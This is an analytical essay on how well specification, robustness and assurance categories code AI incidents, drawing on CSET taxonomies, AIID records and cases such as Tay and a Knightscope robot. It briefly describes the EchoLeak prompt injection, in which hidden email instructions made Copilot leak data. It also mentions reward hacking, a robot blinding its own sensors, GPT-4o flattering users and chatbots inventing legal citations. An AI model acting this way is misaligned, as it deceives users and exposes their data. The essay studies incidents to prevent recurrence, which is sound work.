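# How useful specification, robustness and assurance categories are to AI incident analysts

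## The three categories and the work of an incident analyst

An AI incident is an event that implicates an AI system in harm or near harm. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) describes one in which a social network's software translated "good morning" as "attack them", and the user who had posted the greeting was arrested. Fatal crashes of partly automated cars and false matches by police facial recognition are also incidents. Definitions differ on whether near harm counts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, counts only harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection built mostly from news reports, also counts near harm.

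Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, often sort the technical failures behind AI incidents into three categories. In a specification failure, the builders gave the system the wrong thing to do. In a robustness failure, the system broke under unusual inputs or changed conditions. In an assurance failure, people could not monitor or control the system. Researchers first used these categories to organise research, and people later applied them to accidents, where they are harder to use well because somebody has to prevent a recurrence. From the label "robustness failure", that person can infer that something about the input or the setting probably caused the failure, but not which input it was, why nobody had tested for it, or whether the fix belongs in the training data, the surrounding software or the staff rota.

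### Where the categories come from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had earlier listed five research problems and sorted them by where in the design process things go wrong. Two concern a wrong objective. A system may damage things its objective never mentioned (side effects), or find a way to score well that defeats the point of the task (reward hacking). In the third, scalable oversight, the designer knows the right objective but checking it often is impractical. The last two concern learning. A system may try something disastrous while it explores, or encounter data unlike its training data (distributional shift).

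Amodei and colleagues illustrated their five problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot, which knocks over a vase because that is quicker, or switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess. They chose problems that researchers could start experimenting on at once, and used no accident reports to compile the list. This approach suits a research agenda, but it is a strange way to choose causes of accidents. Their definition of an accident also included "other machine learning-related implementation errors", which none of the five problems covers.

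*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presented small test environments for learning agents under two headings, robustness and specification. Pedro Ortega, a member of that team, set out the three-part version with Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in the 2018 essay *Building Safe Artificial Intelligence*. The organisers of the *Safe Machine Learning* workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, credited the essay and briefly defined the three categories. Specification is defining the system's purpose, robustness is designing it to withstand perturbations, and assurance is monitoring, understanding and controlling its activity before and during operation.

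Those are all things a developer does. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recasts them as ways a deployed system can fail. It illustrates each with invented scenarios, most of which adapt real events.

In the specification example, a truck blocks a freeway during a wildfire, and navigation apps send drivers down side roads that are empty because the residents have evacuated. The fire traps the cars. The apps found roads with little traffic, as designed, but their makers had not designed them to account for fire. In the robustness example, a phone app that detects skin cancer does well in field tests but then misses cancers on dark skin, because the developer trained and tested it mainly on data from northern Europe. In the assurance example, software that routes New York's ambulances suddenly sends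 them all to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice but don't intervene, because the system's odd decisions have always turned out well before.

Each example is clear enough on its own, but the borders between the categories are less clear. The ICLR organisers listed fairness, including sampling bias in the data, under specification. Arnold and Toner put the skin-cancer app, a very clear case of sampling bias, under robustness. Neither choice is a mistake, because the app was used on patients unlike those in its training data, and its objective of doing well on that sample also fell short of what its makers wanted.

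Definitions of assurance also differ. The workshop's definition includes work done before release. Arnold and Toner define an assurance failure as a failure of monitoring or control during operation, though their discussion does cover testing. A company that skipped its pre-release checks therefore has an assurance failure under the workshop's definition, but possibly not under Arnold and Toner's.

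An overview from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, presents the three categories as groups of research problems. It expressly leaves out how to integrate AI systems into existing networks and how to train the people who operate them. Those omissions are reasonable in a research agenda, but an analyst explaining a crash often has to consider both topics.

### Three kinds of analyst

What a label is worth depends a good deal on who reads it and what else that person can see.

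An engineer who maintains a single system has the most information about an incident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) observe in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that developers hold the full documentation, the model itself and a record of what changed between versions. If a user includes a conversation ID in a complaint to OpenAI, staff can find the logs of that exchange. If the system is an AI agent, which carries out tasks by taking actions, the engineer may also have the data that each tool returned and the model's written reasoning, although that reasoning does not always match what produced the output.

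Even this evidence can be incomplete. Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, according to Ezell and colleagues, and some customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing. Full records don't guarantee an explanation either. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then began to flatter users. OpenAI had full access to its own records, but could conclude only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have caused the problem in combination. The label "specification failure" would probably not have helped the engineers, who already knew that the model was optimizing for the wrong thing and needed to find out which change to undo.

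An outside investigator, from a regulator, safety board or university, sees what the company hands over and what the law can compel it to disclose. Ezell and colleagues examine EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker hide instructions in an email and get the assistant to reveal confidential data. From public advisories, they could establish that the software around the model had failed to filter the email, but not whether the model mistook the hidden text for a user's request or recognised it as an outsider's command and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning and the change history of Microsoft's defences. A category can be useful to such an investigator as a hypothesis, because it suggests which documents to ask for.

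Investigators with legal powers can learn much more about an incident than a reporter can learn from the scene. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Press coverage focused on the software, which had not identified a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) contrast this coverage with the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The agency found that the operator had been looking at a phone, and that Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour after each trip but rarely did. It attributed the crash to an inadequate safety culture.

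AI-specific reporting rules are newer. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. Sidhu and colleagues note that the initial report in the European Commission's template covers only what went wrong and the likely cause, while root causes are left to a final report. An analyst who categorises an incident from the initial report is therefore guessing.

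The database editor works with the least detail and the most cases. McGregor set up the AIID so that product managers, risk officers, engineers and researchers could look up what had gone wrong for others, and by 2024 it held more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the job from the editors' own experience. Editors rely on press stories, legal allegations and other public disclosures, which seldom reveal how anyone had configured the system. Some of the missing information is in company files, but some no longer exists because nobody logged it or somebody destroyed the log. A mandatory reporting law would therefore reduce the problem but not end it.

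The editor's sample is skewed as well. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, warn that the press favours surprising or controversial events, that only a very small fraction of reported events reach the AIID, and that those come almost entirely from English-language media. The number of reports attached to an incident often reflects the effort of a single prolific submitter rather than public interest, which McGregor had hoped it would indicate. An editor's count of robustness failures therefore includes only those that journalists noticed and volunteers submitted.

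### Causes and codes

An invented case will help explain the vocabulary. A pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. On Monday an employee shortens its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every user conversation, because customers find the answers too long. The employee removes a line telling the model to pass questions about children's doses to a pharmacist. On Tuesday a dashboard shows that referrals to pharmacists have halved, but nobody is assigned to read it. On Wednesday a father asks how much painkiller to give his daughter. The chatbot quotes the adult dose, and the girl spends a night in hospital.

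The proximate cause is the last failure before the harm, here the wrong dose on the father's screen. The contributing factors are the earlier conditions that made that failure possible or let it go unnoticed: the edit, the lack of any review of it, and the unread dashboard.

Safety professionals sometimes make finer distinctions. In mishap investigation rules it has since replaced, NASA (2017) reserved "contributing factor" for a condition whose removal would not by itself have prevented the outcome. The prompt edit doesn't fit that definition, because restoring one line would have kept the girl out of hospital. NASA would have called the edit an intermediate cause and the organisational gap behind it a root cause. The looser sense suits AI incidents better, because NASA's distinction requires the analyst to know what would have happened otherwise, which Paeth and colleagues list among the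 facts an AI incident editor may never be able to get. Participants in the Belfer Center workshop behind *Learning from Cyber Incidents* doubted the search for a root cause altogether. They reasoned that fields such as aviation have engineered out single points of failure, so the failures that remain always result from a series of contributing factors.

A cause code is a label from a fixed list that records why an incident happened. Investigators who follow NASA's *Human Factors Handbook* (2023) choose from 19 categories, ranging from individual acts to the organisation, and track the codes across many mishaps. A list for the pharmacy might include "configuration change", "missing review" and "unread alert", and an analyst could apply all three to the incident.

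When applied to incidents, the three categories are also a very short list of cause codes. Specification fits the pharmacy case because the instructions no longer expressed what the chain wanted. Assurance fits too, because the warning sat on a screen for a day. Robustness is a weaker fit, but an analyst could argue for it if the chatbot mostly served adults and a question about a child was unusual. An analyst who codes only the proximate cause will probably choose specification, while one who asks why the fault persisted until Wednesday will choose assurance.

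### Four tests of a set of codes

Coverage is the share of incidents in a stated collection that receive at least one substantive code. The remaining incidents, which are unlabelled or marked as unknown, are residue. The choice of collection matters because the AIID also includes deepfakes and other cases where the technology worked as designed and people used it to do harm. Paeth and colleagues think a taxonomy of technical failures need not apply to these cases, and excluding them raises coverage without any change to the codes.

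Coder agreement is how often people who independently code the same incident choose the same label, corrected for chance. Suppose two coders agree on 70 out of 100 incidents, and each labels 60 per cent of them robustness failures, 20 per cent specification failures and 20 per cent assurance failures. Two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree on 44 incidents on average, because 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is (0.70 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or about 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Using a different taxonomy, which records harms, Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between annotators but did not eliminate it.

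A set of codes also has to distinguish between incidents, which a single code reading "the system failed" would not do, despite full coverage and perfect agreement. Three labels spread evenly over 750 incidents would still put 250 under each. Paeth and colleagues give the example of two kinds of incident involving the same make of car, which brakes unexpectedly on a highway in one and misidentifies a stop sign in the other. Ezell and colleagues point out that both could be classified under a coarse taxonomy as collisions due to distributional shift, although engineers would have to fix different things. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether categories can cover everything without overlapping and still be detailed enough to be informative.

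The remaining test is whether a code leads to a corrective action, a change made after an incident to stop it from recurring. The pharmacy could take at least three: restore the deleted line, require a second person to approve prompt edits, or assign someone to the dashboard. "Specification" loosely suggests the first and "assurance" the last. The approval rule would probably prevent the widest range of future problems, but it does not clearly fit either category. *Assessment And Reporting Guidance*, a manual for nuclear facilities, has investigators code every cause and also describe it in terms specific to the event, so that the code never replaces the explanation.

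These tests can conflict. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to file an ambiguous factor under whichever category best helps them find a remedy. That is sound advice for an engineer who needs a quick repair and doesn't need consistent labels across analysts, but it is bad for a database. An engineer who can retrain the model and a manager who can only rewrite its instructions will file the same fault under different categories, each for a good reason. The database's label counts will then partly reflect who filed the incidents.

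## How an incident report is coded under the three categories

In July 2021 CSET and the AIID released a taxonomy for describing incidents in the database. Most of its 28 fields record the harm, the organisations involved or the type of system. One field records causes, with specification, robustness and assurance as the options. Nobody else seems to have coded a public collection of incidents under these categories, so this field is the best available evidence of how they work outside a research agenda.

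### The field and the people who filled it in

*CSETv0*, the AI Incident Database's reference page for this first edition, lists the field as "Causative factors within AI system". A coder marks which types of failure, if any, describe the incident. Specification means the system's behaviour "did not align with the true intentions of its designer, operator, etc." Robustness means the system operated unsafely because of its inputs or because of "features or changes in its environment". Assurance means the system "could not be adequately monitored or controlled during operation". A coder can choose several labels, and "Unknown/unclear" is also an option.

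On the pages for individual incidents, this field is titled "Problem Nature" but has the same definitions, which mix descriptions of a problem with claims about its cause. The robustness definition contains the word "because", so a coder who applies that label is making a claim about cause. The other two labels can be applied without knowing why the incident happened.

The "Unknown/unclear" option is ambiguous as well. A coder might choose it because the reports give too little detail to show why the system failed, or because they explain the failure fully but it fits none of the categories, such as when a cleaner unplugs a sensor. Anyone searching the database later couldn't tell from the label which reason applied.

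In *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, McGregor (2021) credits the taxonomy to himself, Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner of CSET, two other collaborators and "a revolving group of Georgetown students". The students filled in the fields for each incident. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, count 100 annotations from this edition of the taxonomy in the AIID. Students reading public reports therefore did most of the causal analysis, though more experienced coders might not have done much better with the same material.

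### Coding a collision between a robot and a toddler

On 7 July 2016 a Knightscope K5 security robot, five feet tall and weighing 300 pounds, collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California. The boy had a scraped leg and a swollen foot. The AI Incident Database lists the collision as *Incident 51*, with robustness as the only label in the causal field.

The entry links to 27 reports, but not all are independent sources on the incident. Several rely on the mother's interview with a local television station, and one is about a robot that an animal charity in San Francisco had rented to patrol its car park.

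The coder must first establish what happened, but the two main accounts conflict. *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Crowe, 2016) quotes the mother as saying that the robot hit her son's head, that he fell face down and that the robot kept moving. Knightscope (2016) issued a different version the next day, saying that the boy ran towards the robot, which veered left to avoid him, and that he then ran backwards into its front quarter, the robot stopped and he fell. Crowe added this statement to the article on 14 July, so a coder who read the article two days earlier would have seen only the mother's account.

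The AI Incident Database records publicly documented allegations, and its editors don't rule on every factual claim. When accounts conflict, the coder has to choose one or leave out the disputed point. In the first-edition record for Incident 51, the coder's summary covers the collision, the injuries and the company's apology for a "freakish accident", but leaves out the dispute over whether the robot stopped.

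Next, the coder considers specification. Knightscope's chief executive described the company's primary mission as serving public safety, and knocking over a toddler does not serve that mission. The label therefore applies under the written definition, and the coder needs no technical information to assign it.

Alignment researchers use "specification failure" more strictly, to mean that the builders told the system to do the wrong thing. The one clue to this in the reports is Knightscope's statement that the robot's sensors registered no vibration alert and that its motors did not fault as they would if they met an obstacle. Perhaps the engineers had written a collision rule that a toddler was too light to trigger, but this is a guess, because the company did not explain what the robot was supposed to do after an alert.

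In a robustness failure, something in the environment or the inputs must have caused the unsafe behaviour. A running toddler is part of the environment, so the incident fits this written definition too. It is harder to decide whether he was an unusual input. Knightscope claimed thousands of encounters with adults, children and pets without a reported incident. That would make a small child an ordinary input, although one running backwards may not be.

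The answer also depends on whose account the coder believes. If the mother was right, the robot failed either to detect the boy or to respond to him. If the company was right, the robot detected him, swerved and stopped, and it isn't clear that the software failed. Crowe also quotes a shopper who wondered whether the sensors had stopped detecting or the robot was "buggy". The field has no obvious label for a broken sensor, which is not a feature of the environment.

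For assurance, the coder needs to know whether anyone was watching the robot and could have stopped it. Neither Crowe nor Knightscope mentions a remote operator or an emergency stop. The coder rated the robot's autonomy as "High", which in this taxonomy means that no human takes part in carrying out its actions. A robot with that rating could still have a supervisor with an off switch.

The boy's parents said a security guard had told them that the robot had hurt another child a few days earlier. If that is true, somebody knew about the hazard and left the robot on patrol, which would be a good reason to add the assurance label. But the parents' account is secondhand, and it contradicts Knightscope's claim that its robots had no earlier reported incidents.

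A coder could reasonably choose robustness alone. The same reports would also support specification under the written definition, assurance if the guard was right, or "Unknown/unclear" if the coder wanted evidence of a mechanism. To choose between them, an investigator would want the robot's range-sensor logs, its rule for stopping and any earlier complaints, which news reports rarely include.

Another taxonomy in the AIID, Goals, Methods, and Failures, deals with this uncertainty better. Paeth and colleagues report that its coders mark whether a technical cause is known or only potential. CSET's field has no such marker, so a robustness label that a student inferred from a television interview looks the same as one based on an engineer's findings.

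### Definitions that overlap

Even with better reports, the written definition of specification would fit almost any accident, because hardly anyone who designs or operates a system intends it to hurt people. Arnold and Toner's policy brief, published in the same month as the taxonomy, has a narrower wording, in which a system with a specification failure is *trying to achieve* something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended.

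The makers of the skin-cancer app set it the right task, but it did that task badly on dark skin. This is therefore not clearly a specification failure under the brief's wording, but it is one under the field's wording, because nobody intended the app to miss cancers.

CSET's coders evidently used a narrower idea of specification than the field's published definition, and readers of that definition would have to guess what it was. The coders also recorded whether each incident was an accident, meaning that the system caused harm by acting unexpectedly. According to the AI Incident Database, they marked 72 incidents as accidents but only 45 as specification failures, so at least 27 accidents lack the specification label, although a system that causes harm by acting unexpectedly has nearly always departed from somebody's intentions.

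The field's definition of robustness is also looser than the brief's. Arnold and Toner require "abnormal or unexpected inputs", while the field's definition covers any feature of the environment. Any collision between a machine and a person could therefore qualify, because the person is part of the machine's environment.

One event can satisfy all three definitions. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company withdrew it within 24 hours because it had posted racist, sexist and antisemitic tweets. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6*, Tay has all three labels, and each is easy to justify. Specification applies because Tay departed from its designer's intentions, and Microsoft apologised for tweets that did not represent how it had designed Tay. Robustness applies because the failure was caused by inputs from users, who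 taught Tay to post abuse. Assurance applies because control was inadequate, and Tay published the tweets before anyone at Microsoft stopped them.

Tay's assurance label is questionable because the definition requires that people *could not* adequately monitor or control the system. Fortune (2016) quoted the AI expert Azeem Azhar, who thought Microsoft could have blacklisted certain terms, narrowed the scope of Tay's replies or had people moderate it by hand for the first few days. If staff could have moderated Tay, it doesn't meet the definition read literally. But the dispatchers in Arnold and Toner's ambulance scenario could perhaps have intervened too, and the brief still treats that as an assurance failure. CSET therefore probably meant that people did not adequately monitor or control the system, rather than that they could not.

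Overlapping labels are still legitimate, because accidents often have several causes. A field that allowed only one label would have hidden two of Tay's causes. Azhar's suggestions correspond roughly to the three labels. Narrower replies would have brought Tay closer to what Microsoft wanted (specification), a blacklist would have made it harder for hostile users to provoke (robustness), and moderators could have caught whatever got through (assurance). An engineer who saw only "robustness" might have added only the blacklist. Similarly, McGregor says the AIID accepts more than one taxonomy because reasonable people will have good reasons to classify an incident differently.

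Giving an incident several labels is useful when each label adds a separate fact. The robustness and assurance labels do this for Tay, because it would still have been easy to provoke if Microsoft had hired moderators. The specification label, as the field defines it, follows from the fact that something went wrong, since Tay could not have posted racist abuse while behaving as Microsoft intended. A reader who already knows there was an accident therefore learns almost nothing from the label.

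Arnold and Toner's narrower wording would make the label more informative, but a coder would then need to know what objective the designers had given the system. That information was hard to get for Tay. Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016) described it as "near-impossible" to determine exactly what had gone wrong. Students using the narrow definition will often have to choose "Unknown/unclear". They can code from news reports if the definition is broad, but the label then means little.

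### Whether two coders would agree

With definitions this loose, it would help to know how often two coders chose the same labels. Nobody seems to have published a figure for this field. The AIID's page for the taxonomy doesn't include one, and neither does Hoffmann and Frase's account of the taxonomy's successor.

Coders can choose several labels for an incident, so the simplest way to measure agreement is to treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question and calculate its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Suppose two coders decide whether specification applies to each of 100 incidents. Each says yes to half of them, and they agree on 70. Two people guessing at those rates would agree half the time, because 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.40.

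With a rarer label, two coders would need much more raw agreement to reach the same kappa, because they would agree more often by chance. A plain percentage would therefore make the assurance label, which CSET's coders gave to only 16 incidents, look far more reliable than it was. If two people each applied it at random to 16 incidents out of 100, they would agree on about 73 on average, nearly all of them incidents that neither had labelled. Agreement on 70 would be slightly worse than guessing. A kappa of 0.40 would require agreement on about 84, and even then only 8 of the 16 incidents each coder labelled would be the same.

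The evidence for independent double coding, which is needed to calculate a kappa, covers only the second edition. The AIID's page for the first edition includes a statement that two CSET annotators independently classify every incident, but it is part of an introduction to "the second edition". The same wording appears in the AIID's *CSETv1 Charts*, which covers that later edition. The AIID's separate sets of records for individual annotators, such as *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, also belong to the second edition. For the first edition, McGregor mentions the students but not how many of them coded each incident.

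Even there, the final labels would not be enough to calculate agreement between annotators. CSET's annotations went through peer review, and some through a random quality check, before publication. Review can correct mistakes, but the final labels don't show how often two annotators first disagreed. A researcher would need both annotators' original answers for the same incidents.

Hoffmann and Frase describe where the second edition's annotators disagreed. The annotators identified deaths most consistently and disagreed more often about intangible harms, which nobody can observe directly. In one incident, an AI-powered camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would say this only disappointed the fans, while others might say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. News reports usually contain even less information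 about a system's objective or training data than about people's distress, so agreement on causes could well be worse. Two people could test this by recoding the 100 incidents from the same reports without seeing CSET's labels.

### What happened to the field in the second taxonomy

CSET's second taxonomy centres on harm and appears to have no equivalent of the causal field. Hoffmann and Frase don't include one among the details that annotators record, and the AIID's charts for this taxonomy don't show one. Annotators instead look for four elements: an AI system, an affected entity, a harm or reasonable probability of harm to that entity, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour.

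Tay's entry changed accordingly. In the second edition, it has a "yes" for intangible harm and a note about racist and misogynist content, far-right ideology and attacks on certain religions. This would be more useful than three failure labels to someone studying the effects of chatbots, but less useful to an engineer trying to prevent another Tay, because it describes the tweets but not why the system produced them.

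Hoffmann and Frase don't explain why the causal field disappeared, but two of their observations would justify dropping it. Developers rarely disclose how they built their systems, so incident reports often lack technical detail. A system can also cause harm without failing, as the deepfakes in the AIID show, so a coder looking for a technical failure may not find one.

The annotators still had to judge causation, though in a simpler form. An incident counts as AI harm only if the harm would not have occurred had the AI system behaved differently or not been involved. Hoffmann and Frase use this test to exclude a 2017 crash in Delhi, where a driverless metro train hit a wall because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check. The Uber crash in Tempe counts because the car's model was slow to recognise the pedestrian.

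That is a sensible way to define AI harm, but a poor guide to prevention. A company that runs driverless trains would want to know that maintenance staff can leave the brakes off. The Delhi crash remains in the AIID, but an analyst who filtered the database for AI harm would miss it.

CSET applied the second taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped annotating. Its researchers returned to the AIID's reports for *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, to study how AI use leads to harm in practice.

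The AI Incident Database (AIID) now also displays categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository. Software assigns these labels automatically, according to the database's *MIT* page. The causal labels record whether a human or an AI was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional and whether it came before or after deployment. The robot and chatbot incidents are both labelled as caused by AI, unintentional and post-deployment. These labels could not have shown Knightscope whether to check its sensors or Microsoft whether to hire moderators.

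## What share of recorded incidents the categories can code

The best direct evidence on coverage comes from the incidents that Georgetown students coded with the first edition of CSET's taxonomy. The AI Incident Database lists 45 incidents with the specification label, 35 with robustness, 16 with assurance and 22 with "Unknown/unclear". Other fields show that the set contains 100 incidents (for example, 8 involved a death and 92 did not), but the labels add up to 118 because coders could choose more than one label per incident.

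If no coder left the field blank or combined "Unknown/unclear" with another label, the other 78 incidents share 96 labels and coverage is 78 per cent. That is the most natural reading of the totals, but others are possible. Coders were to enter which types of failure, "if any", describe the incident, so some may have left the field empty, which would lower coverage. Others may have added "Unknown/unclear" to another label to express doubt, which would raise it. The totals, together with the labels on Tay and the Knightscope robot, show only that coverage was between 46 and 94 per cent. Counting the individual records in the database, which anyone can download, would settle the question.

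Even if the 78 per cent figure is right, most of those incidents were coded in very little detail. At least 61 of the 78 must have exactly one label, so the causal analysis of each is a single word.

In July 2021 McGregor wrote that CSET had applied its taxonomy "across all incidents admitted to the database". This is consistent with the 22 unknowns, because the students could fill in a record for an incident without finding its cause. McGregor didn't say how many incidents the database held, but about 100 is plausible, since figures that he and a colleague published in November 2022 imply a total of about 330 by that date. CSET later moved to its second taxonomy, and the number of incidents coded with the first stayed at 100.

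Those 100 incidents suited the three categories unusually well. The coders marked 72 as accidents, 24 as unclear and only 4 as deliberate or expected. Specification, robustness and assurance all describe accidental failures, so a collection with more deliberate harm would have been harder to code.

### How the database has changed

The AI Incident Database now contains far more deliberate harm. It displays the MIT AI Risk Repository's labels for 988 incidents, of which 416 (42 per cent) are labelled intentional, 560 unintentional and 12 neither. In the Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which covers more incidents, the intentional share is 51 per cent. The Repository reports that this share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to "lack of capability or robustness" fell.

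*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), which lists recent additions to the database, includes a typical case in which scammers reportedly cloned a young woman's voice and used it to defraud her mother in a fake kidnapping call. The scam worked because the voice generator worked well. An analyst could argue that the developer never intended the generator for fraud and code the case as specification, but that label would not identify anything wrong with the software.

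A language model assigns the MIT labels, so they contain errors. According to *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet summarises and classifies each incident, then rates the severity of the harm separately. Spot checks suggested that about 20 per cent of the severity ratings were one or two points away from a human's. That figure doesn't cover the intent labels, for which the MIT AI Risk Repository gives only a general assurance that the software's labels match expert consensus about as well as two experts' labels match each other. Still, misclassification alone is unlikely to explain the rise in intentional harm, because the most common purpose of the systems in the tracker is generating deepfake video, which people rarely do by accident.

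### Six ways that AI leads to harm

Mia Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (CSET, October 2025) gives a better basis for estimating coverage today. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET had annotated. Because those incidents were not randomly selected and the database had since grown by over half, Hoffmann then tested the mechanisms on a random sample of 200.

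The table defines each mechanism. Its last column applies the three categories, which Hoffmann does not use.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example | Possible category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system for a harmful purpose | Apps that produce fake nude images of real people | None |
| Misuse | A user does harm with a system, against its developer's intentions | Forum users clone celebrities' voices to make hateful recordings | Usually none |
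| Attack | A cyberattack makes a system behave harmfully | A crafted prompt gets a chatbot past its safeguards | Robustness |
| AI failure | A system makes errors, malfunctions, gets worse or produces biased output | An Arkansas algorithm miscalculates disabled people's hours of home care | Any of the three |
| Failed human oversight | People working with a system fail to catch or overrule its mistakes | Reviewers uphold dubious accusations of cheating in an English test | Assurance |
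| Integration harm | A working system does unintended damage in the setting where somebody deploys it | Starbucks's scheduling software gives staff unpredictable hours | Specification, arguably |

Hoffmann linked 89 of the 200 incidents to an AI failure, by far the most common of the six mechanisms. The other 111 arose only from the other five mechanisms. In 48 incidents, Hoffmann could tell that somebody had used AI to do harm but not whether they had misused an existing model or built one for the purpose. One incident can involve several mechanisms, so the six counts add up to more than 200.

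### A rough estimate

If only AI failures can receive one of the three labels, and coders can label 78 per cent of them, as in the 2021 set, the categories can code an estimated 35 per cent of recorded incidents. This is 78 per cent of the AI failure share in Hoffmann's sample, which was 89/200, or 44.5 per cent. The standard error of that share is √(0.445 × 0.555 / 200), about 3.5 percentage points, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 38 to 51 per cent. The corresponding range for coverage is about 29 to 40 per cent.

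The 78 per cent is the less reliable figure because it describes all 100 incidents in the early set, not just the technical failures. If all 22 unknowns were among the 72 accidents, coders labelled 50 of the 72, or 69 per cent, and the estimate drops to 31 per cent. If none were, coders labelled all 72 and the estimate rises to 44.5 per cent.

It also assumes that news reports contain as much information about a failure now as they did in 2021. Atherton's list includes many court filings in which lawyers cited cases that a chatbot had invented. These errors are specification failures under CSET's broad definition, since nobody wanted invented cases, but would often be coded "Unknown/unclear" under Arnold and Toner's narrower one. The share of incidents the categories can code today therefore depends on how strictly the coder reads the definitions, perhaps more than on the incidents themselves.

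Many failures of human oversight fit assurance, so the assumption that only AI failures can be coded is also too strict. Hoffmann describes voice-recognition software that checked whether people had sent someone else to sit an English test needed for UK visas. It flagged 97 per cent of the recordings. Two members of staff had to agree before a flagged result became invalid, but they still invalidated more than half of the flagged results, and the government cancelled visas and began deportations. This closely resembles Arnold and Toner's ambulance scenario. An even clearer case is that some driver-assistance systems have handed control back less than a second before a crash, too late for the driver to control the car.

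Hoffmann reports that most incidents came from unintentional mechanisms. If "most" means more than 100 of the 200, at least 12 incidents involved failed oversight or integration harm but no AI failure. If all 12 were oversight failures, counting them as assurance would raise the estimate from 35 to 41 per cent. Counting 25 such incidents would raise it to 47 per cent. These cases don't need the 0.78 multiplier, because a coder who has established that oversight failed already has enough evidence for the assurance label.

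A generous coder could also count attacks as robustness failures and integration harms as specification failures. Starbucks's software, for instance, optimised shifts for predicted store traffic without accounting for the staff's need for regular hours, much as Amodei and colleagues' cleaning robot took no account of the vase. But at least 48 incidents would still be misuse or harm by design, so coverage could not exceed 76 per cent unless some of those also involved another mechanism.

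A reasonable guess is that the categories can code a third to a half of the incidents in the AIID as of 2025. The lower end applies if an analyst requires a technical failure for every label, and the upper end if the analyst also counts failures by the people supervising the system.

### Checking the estimate against other counts

The MIT labels are broadly consistent with this range. Of the 988 labelled incidents, 253 (26 per cent) are under "lack of capability or robustness". This undercounts technical failures, because each incident appears to have only one risk domain, so a biased hiring tool would probably be filed under discrimination instead. The 57 per cent of incidents labelled unintentional overcounts them, because it includes systems that worked as designed but were used in the wrong place.

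The same labels also show how differently people use the word "specification". MIT's wider domain for system safety and failures has 261 incidents, and only 8 of them fall outside the subdomain for lack of capability or robustness. One of the other subdomains covers AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, including through reward hacking, which is close to what Amodei and colleagues had in mind. It accounts for less than 1 per cent of the labelled incidents, whereas CSET's coders gave the specification label to 45 per cent of theirs. Most of the incidents that CSET called specification failures were probably not examples of the problem that alignment researchers were trying to solve.

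The term "misalignment" can be just as misleading. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) attribute 83.4 per cent of workplace incidents to misaligned AI. This figure does not measure the rate of specification failure, although a reader who knows the alignment literature might think it does.

The researchers used GPT-5 to pick out 286 incidents that happened at work from 1,256 in the AIID. They asked 202 workers and 197 developers what traits an AI system should have for particular tasks, offering 12 pairs of opposites such as practical and imaginative. They counted an incident as misaligned if the system showed the opposite of a trait that workers preferred and the incident would probably not have happened otherwise. For example, a legal research tool that invents cases is too imaginative for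 a lawyer who wanted it to be practical.

The researchers found misalignment in 179 of the 214 workplace incidents they could match to a surveyed task, or 84 per cent. That percentage leaves out the 72 workplace incidents that didn't match any surveyed task. The 179 incidents make up 63 per cent of all 286 workplace incidents.

The study also attributes most of the mismatches to developers, who often preferred the trait that workers did not want. In those cases, the system may have matched its designer's intentions but not its user's. CSET's definition doesn't state whose intentions count when they conflict, so coders could reasonably disagree about whether such an incident is a specification failure.

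The study shows how much work it takes to code the AIID consistently. Two researchers reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 on whether an incident happened at work, a much easier question than why a system failed. GPT-5 first scored 0.66 against their agreed answers, then 0.85 after the researchers revised its instructions. They measured that improvement on the same 100 incidents they had used to find its mistakes, so it may be overstated.

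### What finer technical codes add

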